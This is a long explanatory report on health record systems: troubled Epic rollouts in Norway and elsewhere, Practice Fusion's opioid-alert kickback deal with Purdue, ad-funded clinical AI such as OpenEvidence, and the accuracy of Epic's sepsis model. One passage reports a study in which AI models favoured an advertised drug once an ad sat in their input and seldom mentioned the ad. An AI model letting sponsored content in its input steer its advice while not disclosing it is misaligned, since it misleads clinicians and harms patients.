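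St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim switched to Epic in November 2022, a year later than planned. Discharge summaries, referrals and other messages failed to arrive or arrived with parts missing. Doctors didn't follow up some scan results because of faults in the radiology software, and a few patients had the same scan twice. The hospital kept finding new faults until January 2024.

Staff reported 40% more patient-related incidents per month than before the launch, though most had no serious consequences. New software may make staff more alert to incidents, so the true increase could be smaller. The national health supervisor received 43 warnings of serious events to which the system may have contributed. In April 2024, 84% of doctors and 64% of nurses at St. Olavs told Riksrevisjonen that the system made patients less safe. Only 2.7% of the doctors thought it worked very well, although both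 groups were somewhat happier with it than a year earlier.

Clinicians at the Norwegian hospitals had a lot of say in the design, because Helse Midt-Norge let experts from the health services decide how to adapt Epic's standard product. The parties disagree about what went wrong. The hospitals complained that the process was fragmented and that Epic and the local company gave them too little information. The local company thought that clinicians had kept their old ways of working. Helse Midt-Norge thought that everyone should have stayed closer to Epic's original design. Riksrevisjonen blamed a lack of overall direction, which led to uncoordinated choices and made the system harder to use.

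Users have much less control over software when they are asked in advance what they want than when they can correct it as they use it. With VistA, a VA nurse could try a change on one ward and report problems the next morning, whereas the Norwegian experts had to settle how a system would work for a whole region before anyone had treated a patient with it.

### What recovered in Norway

The second Norwegian launch was in April 2024 at Helse Møre og Romsdal, the hospital trust to the south-west. Testing, training and risk assessments were better this time, and St. Olavs gave advice. Riksrevisjonen found fewer problems in the first months.

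*Analyse av fordeler og ulemper ved Helseplattformen* (Roksvaag, Parmer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the health ministry, found that by 2025 the quality of care at St. Olavs was probably back to its earlier level. The hospital was among the best in the country for waiting times, and its productivity had mostly recovered. Productivity had fallen at Møre og Romsdal and at the region's third trust, which both switched later, even though their launches went more smoothly.

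Patients also gained something. Municipalities can now see who is in hospital and prepare for their discharge, and home care staff work more efficiently because they have up-to-date information. Roksvaag and colleagues think better coordination has probably reduced readmissions. Hospital staff still find the software unintuitive and full of irrelevant information, and the study concludes that it probably makes their work less efficient.

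Norway also provides a better comparison with domestic software than Denmark does, because its three other health regions use DIPS Arena, a Norwegian system. On national measures of quality and coordination, Roksvaag and colleagues found mostly small differences or none between hospitals with DIPS and hospitals with Epic. The study didn't try to establish cause and effect, and these measures don't show how long it takes to write a note. But the results give no sign that Norwegian patients got better hospital care from either the domestic product or the much more ambitious American one.

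Preparing, developing and installing the Norwegian system will cost about 6.7 billion kroner. Running it cost the hospitals about 160 million kroner more in 2023 than originally forecast, and Helse Midt-Norge expects the running costs to keep rising. After the auditors' report, Norway's health minister, Jan Christian Vestre, ruled out asking the region to scrap the system. According to Digi.no's *Helseministeren åpner ikke for å skrote Helseplattformen*, the region's reasons for keeping it were that replacing it would cost billions, could take many years and might not produce anything better.

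### Separating the causes

Ordinary start-up problems explain part of what happened. Messages in Norway eventually arrived, recording errors in Denmark fell, and VA's system crashed less often. But recovery took about two years, which is long for start-up problems, and patients suffered in the meantime. Start-up problems also don't explain the complaints that remained, such as the slow operation notes in Zealand and the poor usability in Trondheim.

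The rushed launches explain more of the trouble. Denmark trained its staff on unfinished software, and Norway's developers changed the system while others were testing it. The later launches in Norway and Michigan seem to have gone more smoothly with broadly the same products, so the products' basic design can't explain the difference. Better preparation explains only part of it, because the vendors had also repaired many faults by then.

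These problems are harder to blame on the software being built for American billing. The Danish regions had to develop the part that records treatment for Danish administrative rules, and that part caused much of the trouble there. Riksrevisjonen also found that Epic's installation method didn't allow for how much more Norwegian health care relies on teamwork between professions and organisations. But these problems came from adapting the product to another country, and VA had similar ones with an American product in American hospitals. Holmgren's comparison showed that clinicians outside the United States spend less time in Epic on average, but this is compatible with a very bad first two years.

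All these cases involved central purchasing without control by users, which makes its effect hard to measure. The best evidence may come from Norway's family doctors, who could refuse the new system. They were happy with their existing software, and by October 2024 only two municipal practices had adopted Epic. Five municipalities had also declined it, and 24 had postponed the decision. The company responded by working on a better version for family doctors. Hospital doctors had to keep using the system, though most said it worked badly.

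Their refusal left gaps in the single record, which was supposed to cover everyone who treats a patient. Riksrevisjonen says that these gaps considerably reduce the record's benefits. A choice that is good for one group of users may be worse for patients who move between groups.

### Which changes helped

The most clearly documented improvement at VA was in testing. In 2021, GAO advised the department to postpone new launches until it had dealt with every critical or high-severity fault found in tests. According to Harris, VA has since launched at multiple sites with no such faults outstanding. The rule is simple, outsiders can check whether it was followed, and it gives the buyer a reason to delay a launch however optimistic people are about it.

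VA also set targets for all nine of the measures it uses to judge the system, including how quickly it deals with requests for changes, which it now aims to keep resolving within 80 days. That is better than having no target, though an on-site VistA programmer would have been quicker.

Other advice from GAO would have given users more power. In 2023, GAO told VA to set targets for user satisfaction and show progress towards them before installing the system at more hospitals. It also asked for an independent assessment of how well the software works in real use. Harris reports that by August 2026 VA had only partly followed the first recommendation and had no plans in place for the assessment. VA still launched the system at 13 hospitals that year.

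## Practice Fusion: a free record system paid for by drug companies

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, offered doctors' offices a free EHR. Tens of thousands of clinicians used it, in millions of visits a month. Unlike doctors at the VA, whose hospitals paid billions of dollars for a record system the doctors hadn't chosen, doctors with small practices could choose the software they used, but drug companies and others paid for it.

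Drug companies paid Practice Fusion to add decision support prompts, known as alerts, to its software. In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken a kickback from an opioid maker to design one of these alerts. The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which quotes Practice Fusion's internal emails. The company accepted the statement as true as part of a deal to avoid prosecution. The statement calls the drug maker "Pharma Co. X", but another Department of Justice document identifies it as Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin.

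### The sales pitch

Purdue sold three extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly. The approved label for the leading one reserved it for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments, including immediate-release opioids, couldn't manage.

The two companies began talking in autumn 2013. Early on, they considered having the EHR check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, for example through questions about past substance abuse. They dropped that idea and instead developed an alert to increase sales. The federal prosecutor in the case said the drug maker also rejected a plan to put addiction warnings in the alert (Mann, 2020, *Health care software firm fined $145M in opioid scheme with drug companies*).

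In April 2014, a colleague warned the sales representative that letting a drug company pay to influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", whereas a banner ad was ordinary marketing.

By March 2015, Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of its leading opioid was falling. The sales representative wrote that doctors were hesitant about high doses because of "mostly political pressure". On 31 March, Practice Fusion's staff went to Purdue's headquarters and proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of the three opioids. These objectives included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's drugs and earned Purdue less.

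Practice Fusion's director of national accounts then estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid sales, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. An earlier version of the estimate put a value on keeping patients on a steady dose for two years and on switching others from immediate-release drugs.

Practice Fusion knew it was illegal to sell an alert based on the sales it would bring. "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal," the director wrote. Staff would explain the figures in person. The proposal also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After a second presentation at Purdue in September 2015, one employee wrote that the product managers had no interest in the research and that "for them, this was all about marketing."

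### How drug marketers edited the alert

The contract took effect in March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, or $959,700 in total. The money came from Purdue's marketing department. Under the contract's written terms, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe Purdue's products.

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert. Purdue's director of online marketing and Practice Fusion's director of national accounts reviewed the drafts and proposed changes that would make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016, for instance, the marketing director asked for a box that doctors could tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. A few days later, a new draft listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked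 experience treating pain or prescribing extended-release opioids, approved the change.

On 15 March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer treatments without opioids and, if a patient did need an opioid, to start with an immediate-release one at the lowest effective dose. People at both companies who were working on the alert read the guideline but did not include its recommendations in the alert.

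Purdue then asked for a menu of treatments taken from a medical journal article, with opioids added. The article warned that it wasn't meant as instruction in treating chronic pain. It also listed extended-release opioids among the risk factors for overdose and described ways to screen patients for addiction, none of which went into the alert. In May, an employee reported that Purdue repeatedly described "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

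### What the doctor saw

The alert went live in July 2016. Suppose a patient saw the doctor for a sprained ankle that month and for a sore back in September, and rated the pain at 5 out of 10 each time. The software would take the doctor through three prompts:

1. At each visit, it encouraged the doctor to record a pain score.
2. Two scores of at least 4 within three months led it to suggest a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life.
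3. Two such scores within four months also led it to suggest a follow-up plan, with a drop-down menu of options.

The menu had nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a pain specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". It gave them all equal weight, even for a patient with two minor injuries who had never taken an opioid.

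The menu named no brand, and a doctor was free to ignore it. Each prompt also had a plausible medical purpose. The contract cited a Medicare quality measure for assessing pain and recording a follow-up plan, and a doctor could easily have thought the alert was there to help meet it. But the measure called for a plan whenever an assessment found pain, while the alert prompted doctors for one only when the pain was chronic or had scored highly more than once.

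### The evidence on prescribing

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared to 97,000 clinicians during 21 million visits with 7.5 million patients. By the time Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019, it had appeared more than 230 million times. That total counts displays of the alert rather than prescriptions, and one patient could account for many displays.

In December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that there had been "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began. Purdue was a client that wanted this result, and the shift could have had other causes.

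The statement of facts also says that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because pain scores and diagnoses triggered two of the three prompts. The clinicians who saw them most often probably had more patients in pain, and might have prescribed more opioids anyway. Practice Fusion accepted the statement's claim that the alert resulted in additional prescriptions, but the statement doesn't give a number. The alert probably had some effect, but how many patients it harmed is unknown.

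Practice Fusion's December presentation also compared how patients fared on different treatments. Only 39% of those on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the worst result of any treatment compared. Neither company treated this as a reason to stop. The result doesn't show that the drugs failed, because patients on them may have had conditions that were harder to treat.

A Purdue lawyer at the meeting noted that the alert hadn't gone through proper legal review and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion sent materials for a review but left out the alert's commercial purpose, and the alert ran for over two more years.

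### Why certification and users missed it

Practice Fusion's EHR was certified, and federal rules provided for decision support alerts in certified software. But certification tested only whether the software's functions worked. A laboratory could confirm that an alert appeared when it should without examining the medical advice a vendor would put in it two years later, or the contract behind that advice. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) says the case exposed a weakness in the federal rules for EHRs. It also calls the case an AI case, although the pain alert followed fixed rules.

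The government alleged Practice Fusion had deceived its certifier too. Certified software had to let a practice export summaries of all its patients' records. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, several versions couldn't do this, and the company later disabled the feature, so practices had to ask for their own data. This would have made a free EHR harder to leave. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme but not these allegations.

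Doctors had little chance of detecting the scheme. They could see the menu, but not the emails or the forecast. A single doctor also couldn't notice a slight shift in prescribing across thousands of practices, which would show up only in pooled data. Practice Fusion had that data and shared its analysis with Purdue. Medicare and other insurers paid for many of the drugs, but a claim for an opioid looks the same whether or not an alert prompted the prescription.

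Federal prosecutors in Vermont uncovered the scheme. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), when prosecutors demanded documents about the drug maker, Practice Fusion tried to limit what it handed over and repeatedly told them that it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018, prosecutors notified the company in writing that it wasn't cooperating, and then pursued part of the investigation covertly. The company began to cooperate only in spring 2019, when prosecutors told it they were ready to bring charges. It then promptly removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

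### The settlement and the case against Purdue

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million:

| Part | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25.4 million | The opioid alert |
| Forfeiture | $959,700 | The fee from Purdue |
| Civil settlements | $118.6 million | Claims over the opioid alert, thirteen other sponsored alerts and false certification |

The criminal fine alone was about 26 times the fee. Up to $5.2 million of the civil money was for states, and the rest went to the federal government.

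The thirteen other alerts involved deals with drug companies between 2014 and 2019. The government alleged that these companies could choose which guidelines an alert relied on, set the criteria for when it appeared and in some cases write its text. No court has tested these allegations. Practice Fusion made detailed admissions in the criminal case but added none in the civil settlement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*.

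Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept to its terms. It had to publish the documents behind the scheme and report any evidence it found of kickbacks to other EHR vendors. An outside organisation had to approve any new sponsored alert. Veradigm (2020), Practice Fusion's parent company, says prosecutors would select that organisation. Mann reported that no executives would face prosecution, although the agreement protects only the company.

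Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three federal felonies. Two were conspiracies to pay kickbacks, one to doctors through a speaker programme and the other to Practice Fusion. The third involved deceiving the Drug Enforcement Administration. In April 2026, a court ordered Purdue to pay a $3.544 billion fine and forfeit another $2 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. These penalties cover all the crimes, of which the EHR scheme was a small part.

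Purdue will pay the federal government far less than these sums. The department will credit up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture for what state, local and tribal governments receive through the company's bankruptcy. Purdue will pay the remaining $225 million to the federal government, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Purdue Pharma Sentenced in Federal Opioid Case*. The sentence came nearly ten years after the alert first appeared. It cleared the way for Purdue to dissolve and fund a $7.4 billion settlement for people harmed by the opioid epidemic, according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026).

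### Free AI tools funded by drug advertising

OpenEvidence runs an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Clinicians use it for free, and the company sells advertising to drug makers, according to MedCity News (2026).

Practice Fusion committed a crime by letting a drug company pay for clinical advice and help write it. OpenEvidence's similar business model is not evidence that it has done the same, and none of the evidence below shows that it has. Practice Fusion's case suggests what a hospital should check before it relies on a free tool.

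The tool has spread quickly. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a *JAMA* study, reports that more than 950,000 American clinicians asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third of the questions were about treatment and 14% about diagnosis. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

Questions about treatment matter most to a drug company. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*, drug and device makers pay for short video ads matched to what a doctor is searching for, and these ads brought in $100 million in 2025. Sacra's investor profile, *OpenEvidence*, estimates that revenue had reached a yearly rate of $300 million by July 2026.

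In December 2026, OpenEvidence offered to connect its tool to any American hospital's certified EHR for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The tool can then use information from a patient's record, such as several years of blood pressure readings (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, more than 60% of questions drew on the record six months after launch. Pennic covers fees but not advertising. A hospital considering the offer would want to know whether its doctors will see ads, and whether a patient's record can influence which ads they see.

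### What separates the ads from the answers

OpenEvidence says that its advertising and answering systems are "fully unconnected", that it marks ads clearly, and that advertisers can never influence an answer. If true, this would rule out what Practice Fusion did. But these are the company's own claims, and Practice Fusion's contract also contained a promise not to promote the sponsor's drugs. To confirm the separation, an outsider would have to inspect the system or compare its answers with and without advertising.

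OpenEvidence's advertising policy, dated August 2024, permits ads that match the subject of the page and "native" ads, which resemble the content around them. The company may change the policy at any time. Even completely separating ads from answers would protect only the answers, because doctors would still see the ads while thinking about a treatment. Drug companies presumably pay for the ads because they expect this to affect some prescriptions.

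The separation matters because drug ads can change which drugs AI models choose. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 general AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 medical cases, with or without a labelled drug ad just before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In free-text answers, they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

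The ads mostly shifted choices among medically appropriate drugs and didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable ones. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this effect, because a model could consistently favour the sponsor's drug and still give acceptable answers.

The size of the effect depended on the model. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), another French-language summary, reports that it exceeded 20 percentage points for Google's three models and ranged from 3 to 18 for OpenAI's, while Anthropic's three most advanced models showed no clear effect. So an AI model won't inevitably follow an ad it has read. Users may also be able to counter the effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short request to the question removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models it tested, though it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. A doctor would need to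 suspect bias before adding such a request.

The Mount Sinai study put the ad directly into the model's input, and it didn't test OpenEvidence. If OpenEvidence's two systems are separate, ads never enter its model's input and the result doesn't apply to OpenEvidence.

### How good the answers are

Independent tests of OpenEvidence's accuracy have produced conflicting results. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that OpenEvidence gave less complete answers than general models and reasoned less well about safety (*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*). The same team published a larger evaluation, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It used 500 medical exam questions, 500 items that measure agreement with clinicians and 100 real questions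 from doctors. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions without knowing which system had written them.

JMIR reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in their methods, and asked the journal to retract the paper. *Battle of the Bots*, an independent test of 15 tools on bone and joint infections, found OpenEvidence to be one of the two best. OpenEvidence has also changed its models since June, and one of them reportedly answered every question correctly on MedQA, the exam benchmark (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). These results don't measure whether advertising affects the choice between two acceptable drugs.

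### Which laws apply

Practice Fusion broke the Anti-Kickback Statute, a federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully solicit or receive payment for recommending something that a federal health programme may pay for, or for arranging for someone to order it. An EHR alert can do both. The crime lies in the corrupt payment, so prosecutors didn't have to show that a particular patient received an unnecessary drug.

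In Practice Fusion's case, the government pointed to four facts: the expected sales justified the fee, the marketing department paid it, marketers helped design the alert, and the alert departed from medical guidelines. An AI tool would raise the same legal problem if a drug company paid to make the tool's answers favour a product. A labelled ad beside an independent answer is a different arrangement, as a Practice Fusion employee noted in 2014. But calling a payment "advertising" wouldn't make it lawful if it also bought influence over the answer.

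Kickbacks can also lead to civil claims under the False Claims Act, because federal programmes end up paying for the resulting prescriptions. Most of Practice Fusion's $145 million came from such claims. The statute covers only items that federal programmes may pay for, but that includes most of the drugs a company would want to advertise to doctors.

Federal rules on drug advertising also apply, and OpenEvidence's policy makes advertisers responsible for following the law. The rules are easier to apply to a video ad than to an AI answer that repeats an advertiser's claims. Shryock notes that regulators are still considering how the rules apply when an AI system's writing includes promotional content.

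## The Epic sepsis model: a prediction tool supplied with the record system

Practice Fusion's pain alert followed fixed rules, and a drug company paid to influence them. Epic supplies its hospital customers with software that uses a statistical model to estimate each patient's risk of an illness and alerts clinicians when the risk looks high. Epic's model for sepsis may be the most widely used machine learning model in health care. No drug company sponsored it and Epic didn't charge for it, but hundreds of hospitals came to use it with very little published evidence that it worked.

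Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, in which the organs start to fail. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a notice from NHLBI, a federal research institute. Common signs are a fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count, all of which can have other causes. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

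### From the chart to an alert

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. The model uses information already in the EHR, such as the patient's age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. It multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

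Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. Suppose a man is recovering from bowel surgery there. His heart rate climbs, a blood test gives a worrying result, and his score rises from 4 to 7. The software alerts the staff, who have to work out whether he has an infection, is bleeding or is simply in pain.

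### Why hospitals switched it on

A hospital with Epic's EHR already had its data where the model could use it, so it could start using the model with little extra work. A rival product would have needed a separate contract and connection to the records. The Michigan researchers who later tested the model blamed its spread on this easy integration and on loose federal regulation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hospitals also wanted to address sepsis, partly because federal agencies judge them on it.

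Epic also offered hospitals money. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a 2021 STAT News investigation into Epic's "honor roll", a scheme that began in 2017. Hospitals that adopted Epic's predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and some health systems got up to $1 million. Epic replied that the scheme was voluntary. Members had to use a sepsis prediction model, but it could come from another vendor or the hospital's own staff.

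Epic's reply means it wasn't strictly paying hospitals to choose its own sepsis model. But a hospital that needed a model to qualify for the money could get Epic's for free, inside software it already used and could hardly afford to replace. Nobody has shown how many hospitals chose Epic's model because of the money. Epic said the scheme encouraged hospitals to adopt useful features, and adoption is easier to measure than whether patients did better.

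### The Michigan test

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. They measured how well it separated patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

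Epic had told customers to expect between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan team got 0.63.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, the results work out as follows for every 1,000 stays:

| Outcome | Stays per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 66 |
| Score high enough for an alert | 181 |
| Alert, and the patient had sepsis | 22 |
| Alert, but no sepsis | 159 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 44 |

The model therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to about 17 of the 22 patients it caught. They did so without its help, because the researchers had excluded stays in which staff could have received an alert. That leaves about five patients per 1,000 whom the model flagged and clinicians hadn't treated in time. Staff would have had to check 181 patients to find those five, or about 38 for each one.

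In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset, not to errors in its calculations. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

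Billing codes were convenient because every hospital has them, but hospitals write them to get paid. A model trained on them can learn each hospital's coding habits as well as clinical patterns.

### When doctors' orders feed the model

The model's inputs caused a related problem. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, a test for lactate (a sign that organs are short of oxygen) and antibiotics. Some of this activity is recorded in the EHR and raises the model's score. The resulting alert may be correct, but by then the doctor already suspects sepsis.

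Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered sepsis tests or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

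In the last row, where an alert would be most useful, the model did no better than chance. The difference is so large because in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

Doctors' orders are only part of the explanation, because the EHR also contains fewer measurements of every kind early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used only data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by more, which suggests that the model did depend on clinicians' suspicions. But the simple model was also close to useless before treatment began, so Epic's model did poorly partly because early sepsis is hard to predict from a chart.

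### Epic's reply

Epic called the 2021 test hypothetical, and Jercich reports the company's main objections in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher threshold to get fewer false alarms. It also said that each hospital needed to tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

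The 183 are the five per 1,000 described above, and they are a fair point in the model's favour. The argument about thresholds is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Tuning could help only to a limited extent, because the first version used the same weights everywhere. Becker's Hospital Review notes that some hospitals reported benefits after refining the model, but that this took at least a year.

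Epic added that customers had complete transparency into the model. MedCity News (2021) reports that hospital administrators could see its formula and inputs. That helps a hospital with statisticians on staff but does little for patients or outside researchers.

Later tests mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model's first version, covering 11 sites, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. One of these studies compared nine hospitals and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

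### Did patients do better?

Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model helps patients, since even accurate predictions can be useless if nobody acts on them. An inaccurate model can still help if it gets treatment to a few patients sooner, so only studies of patient outcomes can show whether a model helps.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health, a health system in South Carolina, after it started using the model. A published before-and-after study there found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues think this study had a high potential for bias. The study identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and a hospital campaigning against sepsis will probably diagnose more mild cases. Patients with mild sepsis rarely die, so the death rate among patients coded as having sepsis can fall even if just as many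 of them die.

A randomised study at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, is much better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to standard sepsis care with or without an early warning system, which alerted the doctor and a pharmacist when it flagged a patient. Flagged patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics significantly faster than those whose alerts stayed hidden, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, pointed out that other studies had tested the score in isolation, which isn't how a hospital would use it.

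The result comes from the emergency department of a single health system, and the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of Epic's model that found no improvement in how quickly patients got antibiotics. Still, the emergency department result is a good reason not to conclude that the first version was worthless everywhere.

Johns Hopkins tracked patients' outcomes after installing a different tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in five of its hospitals. Results published in 2022 showed that patients died less often if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if confirmation took longer or never came. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and clinicians may respond fastest to patients who differ in other ways, so the results don't prove that TREWS saves lives. But the study measured deaths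 after real alerts, and hospitals adopting Epic's model in 2018 had no such data to consult.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the fixed weights, and Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, instead of on billing codes. A hospital can also retrain the model on data from its own past patients.

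The new version is better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

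Most of its alerts are still false. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so one hospital's threshold could be badly wrong for another. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

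Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, for over five months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, but about two-thirds of these were emergency visits by people who then went home, and such patients are fairly easy to distinguish from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Orders for antibiotics no longer explained the model's accuracy, but the AUROC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

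The results also depend on how researchers count alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The usual method takes one score per stay. For a patient with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so a false alarm two days earlier was not counted. By this method, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

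They then checked each hour's score against what happened in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues got better results from a similar analysis, perhaps because the four health systems they studied had all retrained the model.

Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after each alert, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But muting after a false alarm can suppress a correct alert later that day. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

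### Who bore the cost

False alerts took up nurses' and doctors' time. If checking each patient takes ten minutes, then at the rates in the 2021 test, a hospital would spend about 30 hours per 1,000 stays, or six hours for each patient whom clinicians hadn't treated in time. Sepsis is so deadly that those hours would be well spent if each check led to earlier treatment. But clinicians who have seen dozens of false alarms may stop taking the next one seriously, and then the hours would bring very little benefit. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts rose sharply at those hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though they had fewer patients.

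Patients bore the medical risks. A false alert can lead to antibiotics that a patient doesn't need, or take a nurse away from someone sicker. A missed case can do extra harm, but only if clinicians take the lack of an alert as reassurance and become less watchful. None of these studies measured how often that happened. False alerts and missed cases did Epic no comparable harm, apart from the damage to its reputation.

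### What went wrong

The second version of Epic's model did much better than the first with the same kind of hospital records, so the difficulty of predicting sepsis can't be the main reason the first did poorly. Every sepsis model produces many false alarms, but Epic could have used a clinical definition of sepsis from the start.

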